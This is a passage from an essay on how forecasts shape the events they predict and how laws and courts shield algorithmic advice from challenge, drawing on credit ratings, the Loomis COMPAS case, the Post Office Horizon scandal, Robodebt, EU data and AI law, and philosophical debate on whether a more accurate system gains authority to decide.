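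If she always forecast 0% instead, the event would happen 1% of the time and her squared error would be 0.01. Always forecasting 100% would give the same error, but the event would happen 99% of the time. If the event is a bank failure and she cares only about accuracy, she has no reason to prefer the forecast that saves nearly every bank.

Perdomo's introduction describes this result a little too broadly, because the proof covers only tests that treat almost identical forecasts almost identically. Checking the forecasts of exactly 50% separately would show that those events happened 51% of the time, although it would take about 10,000 of them to distinguish this from chance. The example shows that a regulator who requires only calibration could approve a forecaster who provides no useful information. But Perdomo designed it to make his point, so it is not evidence that real forecasts are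 this uninformative.

### Measuring the power to steer

A forecaster can exploit these effects only if people react to her. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposed measuring how far a firm can move a population. Each action open to the firm, such as releasing a different model, would cause some average change in people's behaviour or circumstances. Performative power is the largest of these averages, and it is zero for a forecaster nobody reads. If a firm that now publishes a 5% chance of failure for every bank could publish 90%, it could raise each bank's chance of failing by 85 percentage points, so its performative power over bank failures would be 0.85.

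Hardt and colleagues showed that a firm with little performative power gains little from steering people and may as well just learn from existing data. In their models, a monopoly has the most power when it can treat each person differently, and two competing firms may have none. If two lenders each require a minimum credit score and applicants go to whichever asks for less, competition pushes both minimums down to the lowest score at which the lenders do not lose money. Neither lender can then get applicants to work on their scores by demanding higher ones, because they would go to the other lender.

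This result may not apply to forecasts of bank failures, because depositors can listen to more than one forecaster. Nervous depositors may act on the most alarming forecast, so a second forecaster could make a run more likely.

Researchers have measured performative power mainly by counting clicks. Hardt and colleagues used an earlier study of search advertising, which found that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per viewing, or 21% of the second slot's usual rate. This is a minimum for the search engine's power, because the engine could also act in other ways. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt ran their own experiment with a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results for more than 80 people over five months and about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks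 by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half.

These effects are large, but they come from rankings rather than public forecasts, and clicking on a different link takes almost no effort. Moving savings takes more effort, although the fear of losing them is also a stronger motive.

*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) studies real forecasts from the 2024 US election, using prices on the betting site Polymarket. After the June debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, the price of a bet on Trump rose by 11 cents on the dollar but lost most of the gain within four hours. After the assassination attempt on Trump in July, the price rose by about as much and stayed up. Nechepurenko expects lasting moves to influence people more, especially donors, politicians and journalists. He also reports that the most visible betting platform was the least accurate in that election,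 which suggests that a forecast can become influential without being especially accurate. But his index of influence relies on trading data and a rough guess for one missing quantity, so it does not show that any donor acted differently because of a price.

### Warnings that people heed

A warning may look false because people acted on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that forecast which discharged patients will soon return, so that staff can give those patients extra care.

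Suppose 40% of a group of patients would return without extra care and 20% would return with it. Suppose also that staff provide extra care whenever a system forecasts that 30% or more will return. The system forecasts 40%, everyone gets extra care, and 20% return. An auditor might conclude that the system had forecast twice the true risk. If engineers retrain it on these results, it forecasts 20%, the extra care stops, and 40% return.

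No single forecast can be right here. Perdomo's method would produce forecasts that varied between 30% and just below it, so about half of the patients would get extra care and 30% of all patients would return. These forecasts would pass his tests, yet more patients would return than under the apparently false forecast of 40%. The hospital would do better to ask for two forecasts, 40% without extra care and 20% with it.

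Fybish and Susnjak also describe models that predict whether a patient will die, where the opposite error can be fatal. If doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts death, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction, and nobody learns whether treatment would have worked.

When the minister rescues a bank and it survives, she, like the hospital, may not know whether it would have failed without help. The bank's accounts sometimes help to answer this. If its later losses were larger than all the capital it had before the rescue, it would almost certainly have failed without her. But if she guaranteed its deposits and this prevented a run, there may be no losses to find. An adviser who warned her every month could then claim credit for every bank that survived.

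### Errors about rejected policies

When a minister uses a system to compare policies, she sees only the result of the one she chooses. Suppose the system estimates that rescuing a bank will cost the public €1 billion and that letting it fail will cost €3 billion. The first estimate is correct, but letting the bank fail would cost only €0.5 billion. She rescues the bank, the public pays €1 billion, and she finds that the forecast was accurate. After twenty such cases, the public has paid €10 billion more than it needed to, even though every forecast she could check was accurate.

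Now suppose the system makes the opposite mistake and estimates that letting the bank fail will cost €0.5 billion when it will actually cost €3 billion. The minister refuses the rescue, and the error soon becomes obvious. Mistakes that make a policy look too good therefore tend to be discovered, because someone tries the policy, while those that make it look too bad can last as long as everyone follows the advice.

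More data may not correct a model's mistakes. Fybish and Susnjak note that a bank that uses a model to choose its borrowers may have records only of the loans it approved. If the model wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, the bank never learns whether they would have repaid, and retraining on its own records will not correct the mistake.

The ministry could estimate the effect of refusing a rescue by comparing banks near its threshold. If it rescues every bank with a risk above 10%, it could compare banks at 9% with banks at 11%, which are probably much alike. But it would learn little about a bank at 80%, which it would never let fail.

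### Where forecasts change little

Many forecasts have no effect on what they predict. A storm warning may change how many people drown, but not whether the storm arrives, so meteorologists' track records are a fair test of their skill at predicting storms. A private forecast that nobody acts on also has no effect on the outcome.

Forecasts of distant events usually give people little reason to act now, but they can have an effect if people use them as a timetable. Moore's law began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore as saying that it became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not match that pace. The paper argues that optimistic forecasts about AI may similarly speed up its development by attracting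 money and talented people.

Contestants in forecasting contests have little influence over most of the events they predict. But a forecaster who does well in them may then be trusted when she makes forecasts about banks, and those forecasts can change the outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) predicted that AI forecasts would gain influence as AI systems approached the level of superforecasters, and called for research into self-fulfilling forecasts. AI systems have since approached that level.

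Public forecasts also have less effect when the audience has other sources. Nechepurenko expects a price to matter less if it soon reverses, if other signals dominate or if people do not regard the market as an authority. Depositors might ignore a forecast of 90% if the central bank and two other forecasters had just published 5%. They would have even less reason to run if the government had credibly guaranteed all their deposits. The bank's chance of failing would then stay near 5% whatever anyone published, and a forecaster who kept saying 90% would soon fail a calibration check.

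## How rules and courts shield a system's advice from challenge

Laws, courts and agencies can protect advice from challenge without requiring it to be accurate. Depositors can ignore a forecast they distrust, but a law can make a forecast apply even to people who think it is wrong. Courts and agencies can also let the advice's maker keep the method secret, presume that a computer works, or require anyone who disputes a result to disprove it.

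### Credit ratings as law

A credit rating is a letter grade that forecasts how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1936, the US Comptroller of the Currency barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, wrote ratings into its rule on how much capital brokers must hold in case their bonds lose value. Brokers could hold less capital against bonds with high grades from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", and the SEC decided which firms qualified. Other regulators later relied on the same firms in rules for banks and money market funds.

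Suppose such a rule requires $2 of capital for every $100 of highly rated bonds and $10 for every $100 of other bonds. An analyst who discovers that a highly rated bond is dangerous can tell her firm not to buy it, but competitors who buy it will still need only $2 and will earn more until it fails. If she finds that a low-rated bond is safe, her firm must still hold $10 against it. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that rating agencies were therefore selling "regulatory licenses" as well as information, and could go on selling them even if their ratings were inaccurate.

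The mortgage crisis gave his argument some support. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Of the mortgage securities given this grade in 2006, 83% later lost it. But many investors relied on ratings without any legal duty to do so, so regulation only partly explains why they bought these securities.

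In the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, Congress told federal agencies to find every rule that relied on credit ratings and replace the ratings with a standard of their own. The SEC took ratings out of the brokers' capital rule in 2013 and the money market fund rule in 2015, and was still removing them from another rule in 2023. Banking regulators now tell a bank to judge for itself whether a borrower can meet its commitments, and the bank may consult a rating but not rely on it alone. A small bank with no analysts is now free to disagree with Moody's but has little means of doing so. Investors also write ratings into private contracts, which the Act did not change.

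Congress had more trouble making the agencies answer for mistakes. The Act ended an exemption that had protected them from one kind of investor lawsuit over ratings quoted in offering documents. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings. But SEC rules required issuers of many asset-backed bonds to disclose ratings, so Ford's finance company could not sell new bonds to the public. The day after the Act became law, SEC staff promised not to enforce the disclosure rule, and later extended the promise indefinitely.

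### A secret method in a sentencing court

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report with scores from a program called COMPAS. It rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing the defendant with people who have similar histories. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

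Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the answers. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), pointing out that he could check the 21 questions and answers attached to the report, one of which recorded 12 earlier arrests. He could also argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

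These opportunities mostly concerned the inputs. If the report had recorded 12 arrests when there had been four, Loomis could have corrected it. But he could not have found out whether the correction should lower a score of nine to eight or to four, or whether the program gave arrests too much weight. The secrecy also left the lawyers arguing about what the program did. Loomis said COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court upheld the use of gender without settling who was right.

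The court did limit how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, or treat them as decisive in judging whether an offender can live safely under supervision. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Each report must include a warning to the judge that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, that some studies have raised questions about whether they disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk, that nobody has yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers did not design it for sentencing.

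A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful, but not how far to discount a score of nine. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also applied its limits leniently in Loomis's case. The trial judge had named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, which comes close to what the limits forbid. He later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the court concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". If he was right, the score had no real authority, because a different one would not have changed the sentence. But he said this only after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and a judge who has seen a score cannot easily know what he would have done without it.

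The Wisconsin Supreme Court refused to let Northpointe file a brief. Justice Shirley Abrahamson dissented from that decision, and later wrote separately in the case that most judges are generalists and need more help with this kind of research. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### Horizon and the computer that is presumed right

In Britain, sub-postmasters run local post office branches. From 1999, the Post Office gave them a faulty accounting system called Horizon and held them responsible when it showed that money was missing. By 2015, courts had reportedly convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025).

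A change in the law of England and Wales had made such convictions easier. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer's output had to show that the computer had worked properly, or that no fault had affected the output. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that in 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it must prove that it was working. According to Computer Weekly, the Post Office had backed the change.

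A defendant can seldom get the evidence to rebut the presumption without access to the system, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out. A sub-postmaster could see that the figures were wrong but not why. The records of known bugs belonged to the Post Office and to Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for fuller records before her trial in 2010 and received only some of them. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In Parallel Parliament's *Debates between Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom and Lord Beamish*, Beamish describes another case, in which a woman defending herself explained to the judge why the computer was wrong and the judge dismissed the possibility out of hand.

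In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra and 38 others. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose its problems, and had in effect made defendants prove that no money was missing. In 2024, Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute. The Post Office has resisted similar claims about Capture, the software some branches used before Horizon. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that an influential group told the Post Office in June that there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

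Keeping section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters. A prosecutor who withholds evidence of faults can mislead a court under any rule, and the section's test was easy to meet. In 1993, the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. But the section would have required the Post Office to produce someone to vouch for Horizon, and defence lawyers could have asked that witness about the bugs.

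The presumption remains in force. In its 2025 call for evidence, the Ministry of Justice suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a proposal in February to restore section 69. In March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a more flexible test, under which courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the proposal because the minister preferred to change the court rules. Lord Arbuthnot, who had long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, gave the minister the benefit of the doubt but said this left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place, according to Parallel Parliament.

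Opponents of abolishing the presumption worry about the number of cases involved. Computer evidence now appears in a great many prosecutions, including routine driving cases, and most of it is probably correct. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The drafts concern compliance with existing hearsay law, so they may not change the presumption itself. The amending rules the committee made in June did not change the hearsay rules.

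Other countries are stricter. Citing a letter from the minister, Arbuthnot told the Lords that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating such evidence. He added that their criminal courts had kept working. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed that machine-generated evidence offered without an expert must meet the reliability standard for expert testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The committee was still reviewing the proposal in May 2026. For England, PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics, suggests an intermediate approach with three levels of scrutiny and the burden on the prosecution.

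People can rebut a presumption only if they know they have grounds to. Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process* reports that British police plan to use AI to sort digital evidence, which in some fraud cases runs to more than four million documents. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* warns that companies that build such systems may keep important design choices confidential, even from prosecutors. The defence might never learn that an email helpful to its case existed if a system marked it as irrelevant.

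### Robodebt and the reversed burden of proof

The Australian government made people disprove a computer's result on a much larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, it compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with the annual income in their tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but when the benefits agency had only the annual total, it divided this by 26 and assumed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

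Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and received benefits of A$500 a fortnight for the second half. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the rules reduced benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight (these rates are invented), the agency would conclude she should have received only A$200 a fortnight. It would bill her A$300 for each of the 13 fortnights she received benefits, or A$3,900 in total, although she owed nothing.

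Before Robodebt, the agency's staff would often have asked her employer for the payroll records. Under the scheme, the agency asked her to explain the discrepancy instead. If she did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, the agency could use the average and demand the money. In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

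In July 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the social services department had received internal legal advice in 2014 that income averaging did not comply with the law, and that the proposal put to ministers omitted this advice. The commission recommended that people have a clear way to seek review of automated government decisions, and that the rules and algorithms be open to independent scrutiny.

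Some people challenged their debts and won, but each successful appeal cancelled only one person's debt, and the agency kept sending letters to others. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard such appeals, ruled that the agency had to prove a debt and could not do so by averaging alone. The agency did not appeal against his decisions, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. The government did not concede that a debt calculated this way was invalid until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato.

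Robodebt had no superior knowledge to protect. An opinion article, The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026), points out that even an early version of ChatGPT could spot the flaw in the scheme's logic. Recipients knew their own working lives better than the agency did, but many paid because they could not prove what they knew.

### What overriding a system costs an official

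An official may be legally free to overrule a system and still have good reason not to. Suppose an official suffers a cost of 1 if she follows advice that turns out to be wrong, and a cost of 10 if she overrides advice that turns out to be right. The cost might be a reprimand or a missed promotion. If she thinks the advice has probability *w* of being wrong, following it will cost her *w* on average, and overriding it will cost her 10(1 − *w*). Overriding is better for her only when

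10(1 − *w*) < *w*, or *w* > 10/11.

She should therefore follow the advice unless she is about 91% sure it is wrong. If mistakenly overriding the advice harms her *k* times as much as mistakenly following it, the threshold is *k*/(*k* + 1).

| Cost of a mistaken override, relative to following bad advice | How likely the advice must be wrong before overriding pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
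| 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 50 | 98% |

Suppose a bank examiner has found a type of bank for which the system's advice is wrong 80% of the time. In a hundred such cases, following the advice will produce 80 mistakes and overriding it will produce 20. But if each mistake she makes by overriding counts against her ten times as much as one she makes by following, her total penalty will be 80 for following and 200 for overriding. She will follow the advice, and the public will suffer 60 avoidable mistakes. She knows the advice is probably wrong, so this is not the automation bias that psychologists look for in experiments, and training her to trust machines less would not help.

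Staff can face more blame for overriding a system than for following it even if nobody intends to punish dissent. Suppose supervisors investigate every override that goes wrong but only a tenth of the mistakes that staff make by following the system, and blame both equally when they find them. Staff can then expect ten times as much blame for a wrong override. Following the system can also bring more blame than overriding it. If newspapers would ridicule a minister for obeying a machine, she may reject advice that is probably right.

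Some evidence suggests that officials behave as the calculation predicts. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the category, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Fear of supervisors may partly explain this, but the clerks also had little time and may have thought the computer was objective. Overrides would also be rare if the system were nearly always right, so their rarity does not prove that clerks were afraid.

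Other officials have been more independent. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a risk score for each family. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault made some scores incorrect. The staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones. The Kentucky judges who returned to their old bail habits also often overrode the scores they were given, though their jobs were secure and their ratio was therefore probably low.

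A better test would measure how often overrides prove correct. Officials who wait until they are 91% sure should be right in at least 91% of their overrides, if their confidence is well calibrated. If they are right only half the time, blame probably isn't restraining them.

Managers can also raise the ratio by accident. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted guidance from the state's corrections department that staff could be expected to disagree with a score in about 10% of cases. The department meant the guidance to encourage independent judgement, but an employee who disagreed with 30% of the scores might worry that her supervisor would treat 10% as a limit.

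### What European law gives the person affected

European Union law addresses some of these problems. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards of its own.

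The word "solely" seems to exclude any case in which a person signs the decision, as the minister does. A German case narrowed this exclusion. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave her only an outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA also said that it merely supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The lender could not have explained the score either, because SCHUFA had calculated it.

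In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores. In effect, the EU court based its ruling on the real authority of SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, rather than on the lender's formal authority. The court did not specify how much influence is enough, so a lender whose staff reject a tenth of the scores could argue that it falls outside the rule.

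In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs her interests against the company's.

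This is much more than Loomis received, since he could not find out how much difference a correction would have made. But the GDPR would not have covered his case even in Europe, because a separate EU directive governs data in criminal justice. An explanation can also be clear while the method it describes is bad. If the Australian agency had told recipients that it had divided their income by 26, they would still have needed someone with the power to stop the agency from doing so.

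The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including some that assess people's credit, benefits or risk of offending. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with suitable training, authority and support.

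These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Even then, an overseer will have the power to reverse an output but no protection from blame if she is wrong, so an employer could comply with both articles and leave her ratio at ten.

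Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that a user of a listed high-risk system bases on its output. The decision need not be based solely on that output, so people have this right even if a human signed off on the decision. Article 86 may formally have applied since August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. But its effect before December 2027 is uncertain, because it depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed chapter.

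### Advice that is about nobody in particular

The minister's forecast falls outside all these provisions. A bank is not a natural person, so it has no rights under the GDPR, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include advising ministers on whether banks will fail. The bank's shareholders could go to court under ordinary public law, but judges rarely second-guess economic policy. When Britain nationalised Northern Rock in 2008, the law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no government support, which left its shares worthless. The shareholders sued over this assumption and lost, partly because the courts thought such judgements belonged to the government and Parliament.

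Advice on general policy may affect far more people than a decision about one person or bank, without giving any of them a case to bring. The shareholders could at least show that the decision was about their bank. Suppose the system had instead advised the minister to make every bank hold more capital, and lending to small firms fell as a result. Someone whose employer then closed could not show that the advice had caused her to lose her job, and she would have no score to correct or personal result to ask about. By contrast, the German and Austrian cases each began with a refusal to a named woman, and Robodebt ended after one recipient challenged her own debt in court.

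Governments already use AI in this way. The Point describes a report in which the New South Wales Productivity Commission said that technologies such as AI could raise the state's productivity growth to 2% a year. The Commission repeatedly said that an AI system had powered its modelling, but did not satisfactorily explain how. The British government uses the AI tools Consult, for public consultations, and Extract, for urban planning. Privacy International complains in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) that the public knows too little about how such systems work. If Consult misfiled someone's response, that person would not be told.

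The Point also describes a dispute in Tasmania, where a minister supported a luxury hotel's bid for special planning status because the developer had promised jobs. The state's treasury questioned the numbers. Officials in the premier's department and the planning office called them "reasonable" after using Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot. A resident who objected might persuade a court to review the decision, but the court would normally ask whether the minister had followed the law, not whether the hotel would create the jobs.

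## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

Robodebt miscalculated people's incomes and Horizon miscounted the takings of post office branches, so their outputs clearly should not have prevailed. It is harder to say whether a minister should obey a system that judges better than she does. If following it would leave the public better off, perhaps she should.

That conclusion concerns political authority in the sense of a right, and an argument for it needs three premises:

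1. The system answers some class of questions, such as which banks will fail, more accurately than the people it advises.
2. They will therefore do better if they follow it than if they rely on their own judgement.
3. Whatever would make people do better has a right to be followed.

If all three premises are true, the system has a right to decide those questions, regardless of who won the election. The forecasting contests of 2026 give the first premise some support for short-range questions, although nobody has run such a contest against a finance ministry's staff. The other two premises would need defending even if the system were never wrong.

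### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained how a duty to obey could arise without consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out his "normal justification thesis". Under this thesis, a person normally has authority over someone who is likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to her by treating that person's directives as binding than by trying to act on those reasons directly. The minister already has reason to protect savings and to avoid wasting public money. If she would do both better by obeying the system, the thesis implies that she has a duty to obey it.

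Raz added that an authority should base its directives on the reasons that already apply to the people it directs. An authority on bank rescues should therefore consider depositors and taxpayers, and ignore its supplier's revenue. Raz also held that directives preempt, or replace, the reasons they are based on. If the system's directive were to refuse a rescue, the minister would not weigh it against the hardship of depositors, because the directive should already reflect that hardship. Raz let people depart from a clearly mistaken directive, as long as they do not re-examine every directive to look for mistakes.

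This kind of authority covers people only on questions where they would do worse on their own. The bank's treasurer, who knows its accounts better than the system does, would not have to obey the system. For the same reason, Raz doubted that states have all the authority they claim. He also made an exception for choices that people should make for themselves even if they choose badly. Government psychologists might pick better friends for people than they would pick themselves, but people should still pick their own. Citizens could make a similar argument about how to share a loss between savers and taxpayers.

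The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected to Raz with the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following her instructions. The client may be foolish to ignore her, but she cannot demand that he obey or hold him to account if he doesn't. Raz replied that someone can have a duty to follow directives even if their author has no right to demand it. A defender of Raz could also say that the client is free not to pursue more money. A minister must care about public money, so Darwall's example fits her less well, and she may have a duty to use a good forecast. But she owes that duty to the public, so Parliament can hold her to it but the forecasting system's supplier cannot.

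Other critics say that rulers need a special bond with the people they rule. Raz's *The Problem of Authority* considers whether consent or membership of a community could create that bond. A forecasting system that a ministry has bought has neither the people's consent nor membership of their community.

In an example Thomas Christiano adapted from Bernard Williams, the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would run it worse than anyone else they might appoint. He therefore acts best on his own reasons by following their orders, so the normal justification thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him. Nathan Adams would avoid this result by requiring an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with its power. A system's supplier could perhaps meet that condition on its behalf, but it is hard to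 see how the system itself could.

People also have to know whom to obey. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises Raz's account for requiring that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority can make up for a person's unreliability only if that person does not face very similar problems in adopting a policy of obeying. A minister who cannot judge a bank may be equally unable to judge rival forecasters of banks. A public score of their forecasts helps, because she can understand it even if she cannot read a balance sheet, but there is no score for kinds of rescue that no government has tried.

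### Whether a forecast should replace her own reasons

Raz was mainly concerned with action, but Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applies his theses to belief. If someone conscientiously judges that adopting an authority's belief is more likely to lead her to the truth than working it out herself, then on this view that belief should replace her other reasons for believing or doubting the claim. Zagzebski thinks such a person still governs herself, because her own reflection leads her to the authority. Zagzebski wanted to defend traditional authorities such as the Catholic Church, but Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* notes that she also allows an object or a strategy to be an authority, which seems to leave room for a machine.

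The main argument for preemption is the adviser's track record. Suppose the system answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an official answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 of every 100 questions. If the official overrules the system in a third of these, with no special reason for choosing those cases, her decisions will be right about 83% of the time, compared with 90% if she always deferred.

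Lange replies that an AI system's output should count as one weighty reason alongside the user's other reasons. He thinks she should defer unless the question lies outside the system's validated field, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. In practice this is closer to Zagzebski's view than it sounds, because a user defers whenever none of these exceptions applies. Jennifer Lackey's *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with the authority's.

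### When the system and the official disagree

The same figures show how much the official's opinion is worth. Out of 100 questions, the average results are:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official right | 63 | 7 |
| Official wrong | 27 | 3 |

The system and the official disagree on 34 questions, and the system is right on 27 of them, or 79%. They agree on 66, and are both right on 63, or 95%. Learning that the official disagrees should therefore make anyone less confident in the system's answer, but they should still prefer it to hers.

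Strict preemption has trouble with the 95% of cases in which the official and the system agree. It requires her to discard her own reasons once she hears from the system, so having reached the same conclusion herself cannot make her any more confident. Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that preemption gives problematic results when a person and an authority already share a belief.

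The change in confidence can alter a decision even when the system's answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 troubled banks will fail, and the system and the official are each as accurate about banks that fail as about banks that survive. The system predicts that 50 will survive, and on average five of these fail. As before, a rescue costs €1 billion and prevents a €10 billion loss if the bank would otherwise fail. If the minister relies only on the system, these 50 banks will cost the public €50 billion, whether she rescues all of them or none.

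Suppose the minister also asks the official, who expects 17 of the 50 to fail. On average, 3.5 of those 17 fail, compared with 1.5 of the other 33. If the minister rescues just the 17, she spends €17 billion and can expect to lose €15 billion on the rest, a total of €32 billion. The official is wrong three times as often as the system, and is probably wrong in each of the 17 cases where they disagree, but listening to her still saves the minister €18 billion.

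Private evidence could also change which answer is more likely. When the official and the system disagree, the odds favour the system by 27 to 7, so she needs evidence that is more than about four times as likely if she is right as if the system is. Suppose the system predicts that a bank will fail and the official, having read its accounts, disagrees. Then the head of a rival bank calls to tell her that he has agreed to buy it. If such a call is ten times as likely when a bank will survive as when it will fail, the odds become 27 to 70, and the system's chance of being right falls to 28%. This holds only if neither the system's prediction nor the official's original view already took the sale into account. Rereading the accounts would not change the odds, because she had already used them to reach her view.

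The assumption that their errors are independent favours the official. Suppose she reads the same accounts as the system and makes every mistake it makes, plus others of her own. They will disagree about only 20 questions, and the system will be right about all of them. When they agree, they will be right 87.5% of the time, which is less than the system's average. An official who reads the forecast before forming her own opinion comes closer to this case, and the minister learns very little from her agreement.

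### Why an expert is not yet the boss

The second premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. On questions where the system has a good record, the minister will usually do better by giving its answers great weight, but it does not follow that the system may command her or anyone else.

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better. He calls the step from this knowledge to a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient needs an operation, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority must come from somewhere else.

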